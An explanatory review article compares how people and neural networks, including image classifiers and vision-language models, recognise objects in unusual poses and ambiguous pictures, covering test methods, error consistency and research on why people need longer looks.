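# Where people still recognise objects better than neural networks: unusual viewpoints, broken outlines and ambiguous pictures

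## What is being compared, and how is it measured?

Object recognition is the ability to tell what a thing is by looking at it. People can do this even when changes in angle, light and distance alter almost every point of the image on the retina. Artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, now do as well as people on clear photographs of everyday things. Psychologists and computer scientists therefore compare the two on harder pictures, such as those with unusual viewpoints, broken outlines or ambiguous content.

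In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) noticed that in many of the images people misread at a brief glance, the object's long axis pointed towards the observer, as with a violin, a corkscrew or a crib. When a violin points scroll first at the viewer, its neck shrinks to a stub and the waisted outline of its body disappears. The viewer knows the object but has to recognise it from an outline they almost never see.

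The other case is a photograph of a dalmatian, reduced to black patches on white. In *Hidden Figure*, an entry in an online collection of visual phenomena, Bach writes that newcomers will probably make no sense of it, but that the dog stays obvious once they have spotted it. No single patch is recognisably fur, leaf or shadow, so the difficulty lies in working out which patches belong together and which are background, not in the dog's pose.

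The violin is hard to recognise because it is shown far from its canonical view, the view from which people recognise an object most easily. The canonical view is often the front or the profile, though *A simple optical flow model explains why certain object viewpoints are special* (Stewart, Fleming and Schütz, 2024) describes canonical views as mostly oblique, with much of the surface visible. For a pig, that means a view from slightly in front and to one side. Experimenters can also find the canonical view by testing people. In *Viewpoint dependence and scene context effects generalize to depth rotated three-dimensional objects*, people matched words to objects at six rotations, and the rotation with the best performance served as the canonical view.

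Recognising the dalmatian requires perceptual grouping, which means joining separate image elements into one contour, surface or object. For example, people see one cat behind a picket fence, even though only strips of it are visible. Helpful cues include nearness, similar colour or size, shared movement and smooth continuation, according to *Interactionally Embedded Gestalt Principles of Multimodal Human Communication*. Recognising the dalmatian also requires figure-ground assignment, which means deciding which side of an edge is the object and which is background. When a mug stands on a table, people see the curved edge as part of the mug and the table as continuing behind it. *Directional organization and shape formation* lists the cues that the psychologist Edgar Rubin identified, such as size, symmetry, convexity and whether one region surrounds another.

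### The networks and how to get an answer out of them

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. Its answer is normally the label with the highest score. Engineers train it on labelled photographs, very often from ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 categories. People cannot keep 1,000 labels in mind, so experimenters shorten the list. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used 16 broad categories and averaged the network's probabilities within each, so the score for "dog" was the average across all dog breeds. Ollikka and colleagues used only two labels per image and took the one with the higher score.

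A vision-language model (VLM), such as the GPT, Claude and Gemini models that Ollikka and colleagues tested, takes in images and text together and answers in text. Developers train VLMs on images paired with text, which for an open model such as LLaVA includes instructions about pictures with suitable responses. Scoring a VLM's answers takes care, because a strict rule can reject a correct answer in odd wording and a lenient judge can accept a vague one. Ollikka and colleagues asked what was in the image, offered options A and B, and requested one or two words. They marked any answer outside the options as wrong, and dropped the image if the model returned nothing, as Gemini did a few times. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, extracted the choice from the text with fixed rules. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), a second language model judges each response against a human-verified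 answer.

CLIP and its successor SigLIP fit neither description neatly. They are trained to match images with captions, and they score how well a given label fits a given picture. Ollikka and colleagues count SigLIP as a VLM, while Athreya and Malladi group it with image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. Since CLIP and SigLIP don't write text, they are easiest to think of as image classifiers whose list of labels the experimenter can change.

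A multi-view model learns from several images of one scene to recover camera positions and depth. One such model, VGGT (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), accepts anything from one image to hundreds. For each image, it estimates where the camera stood, how far away every pixel is, and where each visible point lies in space. Its training data included these quantities. It does not output object names, so it cannot be tested by asking it to identify an object.

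In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) used VGGT's measure of confidence in its depth estimates to pick the odd one out from two views of one object and one view of another. They fed VGGT the images in pairs and averaged its confidence for each pair. Two views of the same object should share surface points and give high confidence, so they chose the image whose pairs scored lowest. VGGT had no training on this task.

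When a network returns neither names nor confidence, experimenters can compare the lists of numbers it produces for each image. If the lists for images 1 and 2 are more alike than any other pair, image 3 is the odd one out. They can also train a small extra classifier, called a probe, to read the answer from those numbers. Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, tried both methods on the same images. A probe trained to tell "same object" from "different object" did significantly better than direct comparison, while a more conventional probe failed badly. A low score may therefore reflect the method used to read the answer rather than the network. Athreya and Malladi defend probes by arguing that they cannot add organisation that the network lacks. That seems right, but a probe still practises on many labelled examples of the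 task, whereas the people in the experiment by Bonnen, Fu and colleagues got six practice trials.

### Test formats, chance and viewing time

In free naming, the observer says what the object is without being given options. Experimenters score the errors and often the delay before the answer, which can reveal an effect even when people rarely make errors. *Components of action representations evoked when identifying manipulable objects* reported naming errors of 1.5%, but people took 1,168 milliseconds to name rotated objects and 1,139 to name upright ones. In forced choice, the observer must pick one of the answers offered. In an odd-one-out test, the observer picks the image that does not belong with the others. In the related match-to-sample test, the observer picks the image that shows the same object as a sample. These last two tests don't require names, so they suit unfamiliar shapes.

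Detection is an even easier task. In *Typical viewpoints of objects are better detected than atypical ones*, Center, Gephart and colleagues (2022) asked people only whether a briefly shown picture was an intact object or a scrambled one. People can answer correctly without having any idea what the object was.

Each format has its own chance level, the score that blind guessing would earn. To compare formats, Bonnen, Fu and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that chance became 0 and a perfect score 1. The arithmetic is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), and it does very different things to the same raw score:

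| Format | Chance level | 70% correct, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels, or match-to-sample with two candidates | 50% | 0.40 |
| Odd one out of three images | 33.3% | 0.55 |
| Sixteen labels | 6.25% | 0.68 |
| Free naming | close to 0% | about 0.70 |

Rescaling corrects only for guessing, not for how tempting the wrong options are. Choosing between "stretcher" and "matchstick" is hard when the stretcher's legs look like matchsticks, but choosing between "stretcher" and "jellyfish" for the same picture would be easy. The options can also help the observer. A person baffled by the stretcher can look again, or think back, with both words in mind, and Ollikka and colleagues point out that a VLM may benefit in the same way because it receives the labels along with the image. An image classifier cannot, because its scores are the same whichever two labels are compared. So a score of 70% in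 a two-label test is a poor guide to how often the same observer would have come up with "stretcher" unprompted.

There are still good reasons to use fixed options, chiefly that scoring them needs no judgement. *SSMNBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about people and objects seen from several cameras, defends its multiple-choice format by pointing to the gap of 48.5 percentage points between people and the best model. A gap that large shows that the options don't give the answers away, but it might be a different size if people and models answered in their own words.

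Viewing time is the other major choice. In a timed test, the image appears for a fraction of a second. The brain keeps processing an image after it disappears, so experimenters immediately show a backward mask, a pattern that interrupts this processing. In the timed test by Ollikka and colleagues, the observer looked at a cross and pressed the space bar. Half a second later, the object appeared for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering coloured checkerboard for 500 milliseconds. The two labels then appeared, with no time limit on the answer. In the untimed version, the labels were there from the start and the picture stayed up until the observer responded, which took 2.0 seconds on average.

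The model-vs-human benchmark, a widely used set of distorted photographs with 16 answer categories, shows people each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of random noise. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, say the mask is meant to suppress recurrent processing, in which later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. Many image classifiers have no such feedback, so the mask is meant to make the comparison fairer. However, exposure time has no direct equivalent in a network that keeps no state from one moment to the next, as Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) note in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. Human performance varies with exposure time, so a claim that a network matches people means little unless it specifies how long people saw each image.

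### Comparing mistakes

Two observers can reach the same accuracy and get entirely different images wrong. Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency to measure this. It starts from observed agreement, the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Some agreement is inevitable: two observers who are each right 95% of the time will coincide on most images even if they have nothing in common. The measure, Cohen's kappa, takes that part out:

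kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the chance that the person and the network are both right plus the chance that they are both wrong, if their errors are independent. Suppose the person gets 70% of the images right and the network 67%. They would both be right on 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.469 of the images and both wrong on 0.30 × 0.33 = 0.099, so expected agreement is 0.568. If they actually agree on 0.60 of the images, kappa is (0.60 − 0.568) / (1 − 0.568), or about 0.07. They agree on roughly three more images per 100 than expected by chance.

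A kappa of 0 means that the errors overlap no more than chance predicts, 1 means that they coincide completely, and a negative value means that one observer tends to succeed where the other fails. For values between 0 and 1, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as the share of outcomes that one observer would have to copy from the other to produce the overlap, provided the two are equally accurate. The person and the network in the example have nearly equal accuracies, and their errors overlap as if the network had copied about 7% of the person's hits and misses and was independent on the rest.

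Klein and colleagues also show that kappa can easily be misleading. If one observer is always right, kappa is 0 whatever the other does (and if both are, it is undefined). Unequal accuracies limit how high kappa can be. If two observers have accuracies of 95% and 60%, they can agree on at most 65% of the images, but the agreement expected by chance is already 59%, so kappa cannot exceed about 0.15. Kappa is noisy in small samples, and in their simulations the 95% confidence interval still spanned 0.2 at 400 trials. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and accuracies around 75%. Many experiments with people use far fewer trials. Ollikka and colleagues had 96 rotated images, and Athreya and Malladi used 80 silhouettes, so small differences between individual networks in such data are not very reliable.

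Even a high kappa is limited evidence of a shared strategy, because Geirhos and colleagues call shared errors a necessary but not a sufficient sign of one. Image preparation alone can also change kappa. Wolff and colleagues raised one network's kappa with people from 0.28 to 0.37 by blurring its input. Accuracy is not a substitute for kappa. Of the 45 models that Athreya and Malladi tested, 34 named silhouettes more accurately than people did, but only four of those 34 were as consistent with people as people were with one another.

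### How a comparison can be unfair

If people are tested only on pictures that a network got wrong, they will probably beat the network, and the result can't be generalised to other pictures. Ollikka and colleagues' study has a mild form of this bias. They rendered 180 random rotations of each of 51 objects and ran them through an image classifier called EfficientNet. For each object they kept one rotation that it labelled correctly and, for 45 of the objects, one that it got wrong. In the second group, they used its wrong answer as the alternative label. They left EfficientNet out of the comparison, but other networks tend to make the same mistakes, so the bias carries over. To address this, they reported the two groups separately, and people did better than the image classifiers in both. A subtler bias remains because they used only objects that EfficientNet named correctly when upright,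 which pushes the upright scores of similar networks towards 100% and makes their fall on rotated objects look steeper.

Selection can favour people just as easily. *SSMNBench* uses randomly chosen camera views, but only ones from which people could answer. This sensibly excludes unanswerable questions, though it also excludes every image that a network could read and a person could not.

Funke and colleagues examined a case where this kind of selection changed the conclusion. Shimon Ullman and colleagues had cropped and coarsened photographs until most people could no longer name the object. At that limit, a tiny further reduction lowered the share of people who succeeded by an average of 0.71, while the drop for computer vision algorithms on the same crops was 0.14. Ullman's group concluded that the algorithms lacked features critical for recognition. But they had used people's performance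 to choose the crops. When Funke and colleagues repeated the search using a network's performance instead, the network's average drop was 0.99, which shows that it also has a sharp limit, but at different crops from people.

Another problem is that some test pictures are famous. The dalmatian picture probably first appeared in *Life* magazine in February 1965, and it has circulated ever since with its answer attached; Bach's page has "Dalmatian Dog" in the title. A VLM trained on text and images from the web may well have been trained on this picture, so it could get the right answer by recalling a caption. People who know the picture have the same advantage, but an experimenter can ask them whether they have seen it before. Less famous images can have a similar problem. The photographs behind the model-vs-human benchmark come from ImageNet's training set, so a network trained on ImageNet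 has already been given the undistorted originals with their labels, while the people in the experiment had not seen them. Using new photographs, converted or distorted in the same way, avoids both problems.

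## Can people still name objects in unusual poses better than networks can?

In a 2024 comparison, people recognised objects in unusual poses far more reliably than image classifiers did. They also beat most of the vision-language models tested, but Google's Gemini models did about as well as people. Earlier studies, which had tested only networks, motivated the comparison.

### Early tests on networks alone

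Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought about 100 digital 3D models of objects and kept the 30 best, of which 20 were vehicles and 10 were street items such as traffic lights. They mainly tested Inception-v3, an image classifier that Google had trained on ImageNet. It correctly labelled 83% of pictures showing the objects from ordinary angles, compared with 77% of ImageNet's own photographs. When the researchers gave each object a random orientation, position and distance from the camera, accuracy for the median object fell to 3.09%.

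Rotation caused only part of that fall. An object could also be tiny, or too close to fit in the frame, and the correct answers came mostly from positions near the camera. To study one change at a time, Alcorn and colleagues started from random poses that the network had labelled correctly and changed only one angle. The smallest tilt that produced a wrong label was typically about 8 degrees. When they picked a new tilt at random, the label was wrong 83% of the time.

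They also checked whether other networks failed on the same pictures. AlexNet, an older classifier, mislabelled 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently got wrong, but it also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses, so the first figure is little evidence of a shared weakness. The wrong labels are better evidence. ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 on 27.7% of these pictures, although it had 1,000 labels to choose from.

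Training a network on pictures of vehicles in unusual poses helped it recognise those particular vehicles, but little of the improvement carried over to other vehicles of the same type. After Alcorn and colleagues added such pictures to AlexNet's training data, its error rate on the same 30 objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same categories, its error rate was still 89.2%.

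In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) isolated the effect of rotation more carefully. They took 17 objects, including a jeep, a forklift and a park bench, and turned each about one axis at a time in steps of two degrees. Each object appeared against two matching scenes and a plain grey background, which gave about 27,500 pictures. Across 38 image classifiers, accuracy was on average 29.5 percentage points lower for these rotated objects than for the same objects within 10 degrees of upright. The drop ranged from 14.5 points, for a version of EfficientNet trained on 300 million images, to 45.5 points. All the networks did worst when the object was about 90 degrees from upright.

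Abbas and Deny's results also help explain why Alcorn and colleagues found such low scores. When Abbas and Deny both rotated and shrank an object, accuracy was close to the product of the accuracies for each change alone. A network that scores 80% under each change would therefore score about 64% under both. Alcorn and colleagues varied orientation, position and distance together, and they used weaker networks.

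Neither study measured how well people do on the same pictures. Some of the networks' failures were probably unavoidable. A hammerhead shark seen from an angle that hides its head looks like any other shark, and Abbas and Deny expected people to get it wrong too. Other failures looked avoidable, such as when the best network labelled a sideways cannon as a harp or a guillotine. But examining the networks' mistakes can't show how often people would make the same ones.

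Newer models have superseded all of these networks. The drops of 14.5 and 29.5 points are for image classifiers available in 2022, and don't show how current models would do.

### People and networks on the same pictures

Ollikka and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) compared people with networks on 147 rendered pictures of 51 kinds of object, 51 upright and 96 rotated. The 24 observers were Finnish students aged 19 to 54. Recognising an object in one pose makes it easier to recognise in another, so each person saw 17 upright and 32 rotated pictures, never the same object in two poses. The networks labelled all 147. Both people and networks chose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would score 50%.

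| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
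| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

Without a time limit, rotation did not measurably reduce people's accuracy. Their accuracy on rotated objects was 98.9%, or about four wrong answers out of 384 from twelve people. They also made a few mistakes on upright objects, which Ollikka and colleagues attributed to pressing the wrong key or misunderstanding a label.

The five image classifiers almost never failed on upright objects, but their accuracy dropped by more than 32 points on rotated ones. Their scores, rescaled to correct for guessing, fell from 0.99 to 0.34. The best classifier, SWAG, was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images and scored only 70.1% on rotated objects. The computer-generated look of the pictures can't explain the drop, because all five classifiers scored between 91% and 100% when the researchers turned the objects by no more than 10 degrees.

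The table leaves out EfficientNet, the strongest classifier in Abbas and Deny's study, because it was used in choosing the pictures. The five classifiers in the table were strong networks for their time, but they do not include the best one known for this task.

The VLMs varied much more. Claude 3 Opus got 45.8% of the rotated objects right, which is no better than guessing. Its score could fall slightly below 50% because an answer outside the two options counted as wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5%, in the same range as the image classifiers. GPT-4o reached 84.8%, well above SWAG but 14 points behind people. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 96.6% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%.

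The Gemini results rule out any general claim that people recognise rotated objects better than neural networks do. Gemini 1.5 Flash and the human observers differed by 1.2 percentage points, or roughly one picture in 96. The study supports the narrower claim that people beat all five image classifiers and five of the seven VLMs. It doesn't establish that Gemini recognises objects as well as people do, because both scores are so close to 100% that a harder test might still separate them.

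It is unclear why Gemini did so well. A VLM may reprocess the picture using both labels, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude and GPT models received the labels in the same way. It also doesn't explain why SigLIP did about as well as GPT-4o, since SigLIP processes the picture separately from the labels and can't use one to reinterpret the other.

Training data is another possible explanation. Gemini may have been trained on more images, or on more pictures of rotated objects. It may also have been trained on pictures of the same objects, since the 3D models came from Sketchfab, a public website for sharing them. Its training data is less likely to have included the exact pictures used in the test, because the researchers rendered the rotated views themselves. Google has published too little about the training data to determine whether it explains the result.

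### Brief glimpses and different mistakes

With only 40 milliseconds to look, people got 69.8% of the rotated objects right, close to the image classifiers' 67.1%. The scores were close partly because such a short exposure also made upright objects harder for people. Rotation itself lowered people's accuracy by about 20 points, compared with more than 32 for the classifiers. At 150 milliseconds, people were back to 98.0% on upright objects and reached 88.4% on rotated ones, where only the two Geminis did better.

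The improvement from 40 to 150 milliseconds is solid evidence that viewing time matters, because two groups of twelve people did the same task and only the exposure differed. The further rise to 98.9% is harder to interpret, because the untimed test differed in more than exposure and people had already glimpsed the same pictures in the timed test. Ollikka and colleagues expected the earlier glimpse to make little difference because the untimed task was so easy. They suspect that the extra time allows recurrent processing, among other possibilities.

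People scored about as well as image classifiers at 40 milliseconds, but they did not seem to find the same pictures hard. Ollikka and colleagues grouped the rotated pictures by whether EfficientNet had labelled them correctly. The pictures EfficientNet got wrong were also harder for the five classifiers, which averaged 54.2% on them and 80.0% on the rest. People's scores did not differ significantly between the two groups, even at 40 milliseconds.

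Most VLMs resembled the classifiers here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 32 points worse on the pictures that EfficientNet got wrong than on the others, and GPT-4o did 18 points worse. The difference was 4.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3 Opus also had a small difference, but only because it did badly on both groups.

Error consistency supported the same conclusion. The classifiers' mistakes overlapped significantly more with one another's than with those of people who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds. The statistical support is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.0004 suggests, because the test treats 30 pairings as independent when they come from only five networks and four composite observers, each combining three people's answers. Choosing pictures by whether EfficientNet misclassified them also makes other networks look more alike, because it mixes pictures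 that are easy for networks with ones that are hard.

A separate experiment supports the conclusion. In *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks*, Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues (2024) had 15 people sort pictures of 176 rotated objects into 16 categories. Each person completed 1,280 trials after practice, enough by Klein and colleagues' standard. Errors were again highly consistent among networks, moderately consistent among people, and much less consistent between people and networks.

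Individual pictures suggest what the difference might be. For the stretcher, all five classifiers chose "matchstick", while most people chose "stretcher" after a 40-millisecond glimpse. Ollikka and colleagues think that the networks responded to the legs, while people took in an overall structure that a box of matches does not have. Most people misidentified a jellyfish that the networks got right. People may have glimpsed only a shape and colour that would also fit a lampshade, while the networks possibly used the fine markings on its body.

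So people may rely more on the arrangement of the whole object, and networks more on its details. This is a reasonable guess, but Ollikka and colleagues formed it by looking at the pictures after they knew the results. They say that testing it would require changing an object's texture but not its structure.

### Did the pictures and labels favour people?

People's lead doesn't depend on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had mislabelled, which made up nearly half of the set. On the 51 poses that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, people were nearly 100% accurate, while SWAG, the best of the five classifiers on rotated objects overall, scored 82%. Choosing poses that one network had labelled correctly should, if anything, have favoured the other networks.

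The selection of pictures affects the size of the gap. Ollikka and colleagues cite a 14.5% failure rate for EfficientNet on random poses, but 47% of the rotated pictures they used were ones it had failed on. If that share had been 14.5%, the five classifiers would have averaged about 76% correct instead of 67%. This estimate is rough because the 14.5% comes from the earlier study, which used different objects. Even at 76%, the classifiers would still be far behind people.

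Al-Tahan and colleagues varied the viewing angle systematically. Their observers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and had at most 1.5 seconds to choose a category. People did better than the networks across the range of rotations. Both did worse when an object was turned to its side, and worse still when it was shown from above or below, but people and networks failed on different pictures.

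The choice of labels may be a bigger problem. Many of the wrong answers that EfficientNet supplied would not tempt a person. The observer had to tell a canoe from a toaster, a dial telephone from a joystick, and a combination lock from an airship. Someone who could make out only a long, hollow shape would still choose "canoe" over "toaster". People might therefore score well below 98.9% if they had to name the objects without being given two labels to choose from.

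The VLMs could have benefited from the same easy choices. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that weak wrong options in multiple-choice tests inflate VLMs' scores. An option that misled EfficientNet might not mislead Gemini, which may have ruled out "toaster" as easily as people did. Both the 97.7% and the 98.9% come from choosing between two words, and naming the object without options could lower one score more than the other.

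The wording of the prompt had a smaller effect. Ollikka and colleagues chose a prompt that worked well for all the VLMs. Swapping the order of the two labels changed nothing, but on the poses that EfficientNet had failed, a different prompt raised GPT-4o from 76% to 78% and lowered Gemini from 95% to 91%. A difference of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one VLM is better than another, but no plausible rewording would close the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini.

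The pictures also showed computer-generated objects with no background, so that only the rotation could explain a change in score. The lack of background probably didn't handicap the strongest classifiers. Abbas and Deny found that their best networks, including SWAG, did better on rotated objects without the natural background, apparently because an upright scene clashed with an overturned object. Weaker networks did better with the upright scene. But real rooms have shadows, clutter and poor light, and a test without these can't show how people and networks cope with them.

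### Photographs of real objects

The best-known test with real photographs is ObjectNet. To build it, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph things in their own homes. An animated box on the phone's screen showed how to turn the object, and the instructions specified one of four rooms and one of three camera angles. The 50,000 photographs cover 313 kinds of household object and include chairs lying on their backs and other arrangements that people seldom photograph.

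Barbu and colleagues tested six image classifiers on the 113 ObjectNet categories that also appear in ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same categories. ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, got 29% right. Retraining its last layer on 16 ObjectNet photographs per category raised that to 45%, and using half of the dataset raised it only to 50%. Familiarity with the style of the photographs was evidently not enough to close the gap with ImageNet.

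Rotation's share of the drop is less certain. Barbu and colleagues report a gap of about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and about 15 points each for room and camera angle. They ranked the conditions within each category and averaged the ranks. This method produces a gap even when the conditions have no effect, because one always scores highest by chance. With about 40 photographs per room in each category, chance alone could separate the best room from the worst by 10 points or more.

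Clutter, as well as unusual poses, may have caused some of the networks' original failures. Barbu and colleagues describe their objects as mostly centred and unobstructed, but *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, found that networks did about 20 to 30% better when given the object alone instead of the whole photograph. The reanalysis still found ObjectNet much harder than ImageNet, and noted that some of ObjectNet's objects are extremely difficult for people too.

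Humans score around 95% on ObjectNet, but Barbu and colleagues call this figure preliminary. It comes from seven annotators who said which objects were present in a scene, which is a different task from picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. People most often failed on unusual examples of an object and on views that hid nearly all its distinctive features.

Networks have become much better at recognising the objects in these photographs since 2019. HyperAI's leaderboard *image classification on objectnet* gathers scores from different papers. It lists 35.8% for NASNet-A, one of the original six networks, and 72.2% for ALIGN, which learned by matching images with captions. The comparison is approximate because the entries differ in training and method. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) still described people as better than object recognisers, including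 on datasets designed to be hard for machines. These sources do not cover the models of 2026.

Photographs from less extreme angles are much easier for networks. Abbas and Deny tested networks on about 10,000 frames from videos that people had filmed while walking around everyday objects. Such videos show the back and sides of a chair, but not how it looks upside down. Average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, and four networks trained on very large datasets showed almost no drop. By 2022, the best classifiers could already handle the views people see when they walk around an object, but they still had trouble with views that people rarely photograph.

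Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Ollikka and colleagues' test on 2026 models, so it is unknown how people and networks now compare on it. The models that lost to people in 2024 are now several generations old. Gemini 1.5 Flash was already within about one picture of the human score, so many current VLMs would probably also score near 100%. If so, a rerun with the same two labels would do little to show who is better. A more useful test would have people and networks name new objects without being given labels, from angles that leave people unsure.

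## Why do people need a longer look at an unusual pose?

Nobody knows for certain why people need longer to recognise an object in an unusual pose. The extra time may let the brain gather more evidence, send signals back through the visual system, or draw on memory and eye movements. In the test by Ollikka and colleagues, people's accuracy on rotated objects rose from about 70% with 40 milliseconds of viewing to 88% with 150, but the experiment couldn't show what caused the improvement.

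The simplest explanation is that the brain accumulates evidence over time. Neurons respond noisily, so their activity averaged over a longer period is a more reliable guide to what is in front of the eyes. Coarse and fine details also reach the visual cortex at different times. An unusual pose could slow this process. If few neurons respond strongly to a car seen from below, their combined signal will take longer to reach the level needed for a decision. David Perrett and colleagues made this argument in 1998 about cells that respond to faces.

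People may also need the time for feedback. Signals from the eye first pass through a series of visual areas, mostly in one direction. Recurrent processing, the feedback from later areas to earlier ones, starts after about 80 milliseconds. A first impression of "something with legs" could then change how an earlier area processes an ambiguous edge. Ollikka and colleagues point out that feedback and accumulation are compatible, because recurrent circuits may do the accumulating.

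Finally, the visual system exchanges signals with other parts of the brain. A memory region in the temporal lobe seems to combine information from several glances, and the frontal eye fields help to direct the eyes between parts of an object. Ollikka and colleagues estimate that these exchanges start at 150 milliseconds or later, so they doubt that the exchanges could explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds. They could more easily explain the near-perfect scores in the untimed test. The timing argument isn't conclusive, though, because people could keep thinking about a picture after it had disappeared.

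Backward masking doesn't show which process needs the extra time either. The mask's signal follows the picture's through the same visual areas, so by the time feedback about the picture returns to an early area, that area is already responding to the mask. On the usual account, the mask therefore interrupts recurrent processing but spares the first sweep. Brain recordings from 31 people in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* fit this account. Whether the mask came early or late, researchers could tell from the recordings which of 24 objects a person was seeing, starting about 70 milliseconds after it appeared. But a mask also cuts off the supply of evidence. If it lowers accuracy, people needed more time with the picture, and they could have been using that time for recurrent processing or for gathering evidence.

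### Do people turn the object upright in their heads?

Another idea is that people imagine the object turning until it reaches a familiar position. The classic evidence comes from *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971). Eight adults saw 1,600 pairs of line drawings of unfamiliar shapes, each made of ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. They pulled one lever if the two drawings showed the same shape and another if they didn't. The shapes in the "different" pairs were mirror images, so people couldn't answer by spotting a single distinctive part.

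When matching shapes had the same orientation, people took about one second to respond. Response time rose linearly with the angle between the shapes, reaching four to six seconds at 180 degrees, a rate of about 60 degrees per second. All eight people said they had imagined turning one shape to line up with the other. Turning a shape in depth took no longer than turning it within the plane of the picture, even though turning it in depth changes the drawing much more. People seemed to be working with a solid shape rather than the flat drawing.

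Telling a shape from its mirror image is a different task from naming an object, so Jolicoeur (1985), in *The time to name disoriented natural objects*, measured how quickly people named pictures of familiar things rotated within the picture plane. When people first saw the black-and-white outline drawings, they took about 280 milliseconds longer to name those rotated 120 degrees than those shown upright. The delay was only about 100 milliseconds for a different set of drawings in watercolour, perhaps because colour looks the same at any angle. Upside-down outline drawings were easier to name than the trend at smaller angles predicted.

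Practice shortened the delay, but only for the objects people had practised on. In one experiment, 36 students named a set of objects five times, at a different angle each time, and then switched to a new set. Rotation slowed them as much on the new set as it had at the start, so they had learned something about the particular objects rather than how to deal with rotation in general.

Jolicoeur also asked people whether each object would face left or right if it were upright, a question people probably answer by mental rotation. As the tilt increased from 0 to 120 degrees, their response times rose about as steeply as the naming times, which suggested that naming might involve mental rotation too. If so, people were turning the outline drawings at about 430 degrees per second, seven times the speed found for Shepard and Metzler's unfamiliar shapes.

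Thirteen years later, Jolicoeur published evidence against his own suggestion that people mentally rotate objects to name them. In *The influence of perceived rotary motion on the recognition of rotated objects*, Jolicoeur, Corballis and Lawson (1998) had people watch a spinning wheel, which makes a still picture shown afterwards appear to turn the other way. If people mentally rotate the object, they should name it faster when the illusion turns it towards upright and slower when the illusion turns it away. The direction of the illusion affected left-right judgements, though mostly when the apparent motion was clockwise. It had no detectable effect on naming times. A second experiment, in which the drawings really turned, gave the same result. This is fairly strong evidence that people don't need mental rotation to name an object, even though they name rotated objects more slowly.

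These naming experiments only tilted flat drawings. Many of the rotations in Ollikka and colleagues' test also hid parts of the object or foreshortened it, as when a violin points at the viewer. In *The Combined Effects of Plane Disorientation and Foreshortening on Picture Naming*, Lawson, Humphreys and Jolicoeur (2000) found that tilt and foreshortening each made objects harder to name, and that neither changed the effect of the other. People may therefore deal with them separately, in which case the timings for tilted drawings are a poor guide to how long people need to recognise the foreshortened violin.

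In *The effects of plane rotation on the recognition of brief masked pictures* (1998), rotation impaired recognition more when the wrong answer options looked similar to the object. Many of the wrong options in Ollikka and colleagues' test were easy to rule out, so that test may understate how much time people need.

### When does the brain reach an answer?

Recordings from monkeys show that the brain takes longer to identify the objects in some pictures than in others. Kar and colleagues (2019) tested people, macaques and AlexNet on 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object. Some pictures showed objects from varied angles against cluttered backgrounds, and others showed objects that were partly hidden or misshapen. The researchers chose 266 "challenge" pictures that the monkeys recognised much better than AlexNet did, and 149 control pictures that both recognised about equally well.

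They then recorded from 424 sites in two monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. They trained a simple classifier to identify the object from each 10 milliseconds of the neurons' activity, and noted when it became as accurate as the monkeys. That typically happened 115 milliseconds after a control picture appeared and 145 milliseconds after a challenge picture. The neurons started responding to both kinds of picture at the same time, so the 30-millisecond delay did not arise in the eye.

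People also took 25 milliseconds longer to respond to the challenge pictures. A mask impaired recognition of these pictures more than recognition of the controls at exposures of up to 167 milliseconds, but not at 267.

AlexNet's internal features predicted 44% of the explainable variation in the neurons' early responses, but less than 20% in their late responses. Networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses better, and so did a small recurrent network. Kar and colleagues think the brain may get the benefit of extra layers by using the same circuits repeatedly. The evidence for this is indirect, because they measured when the answer emerged and did not trace the feedback that might have produced it.

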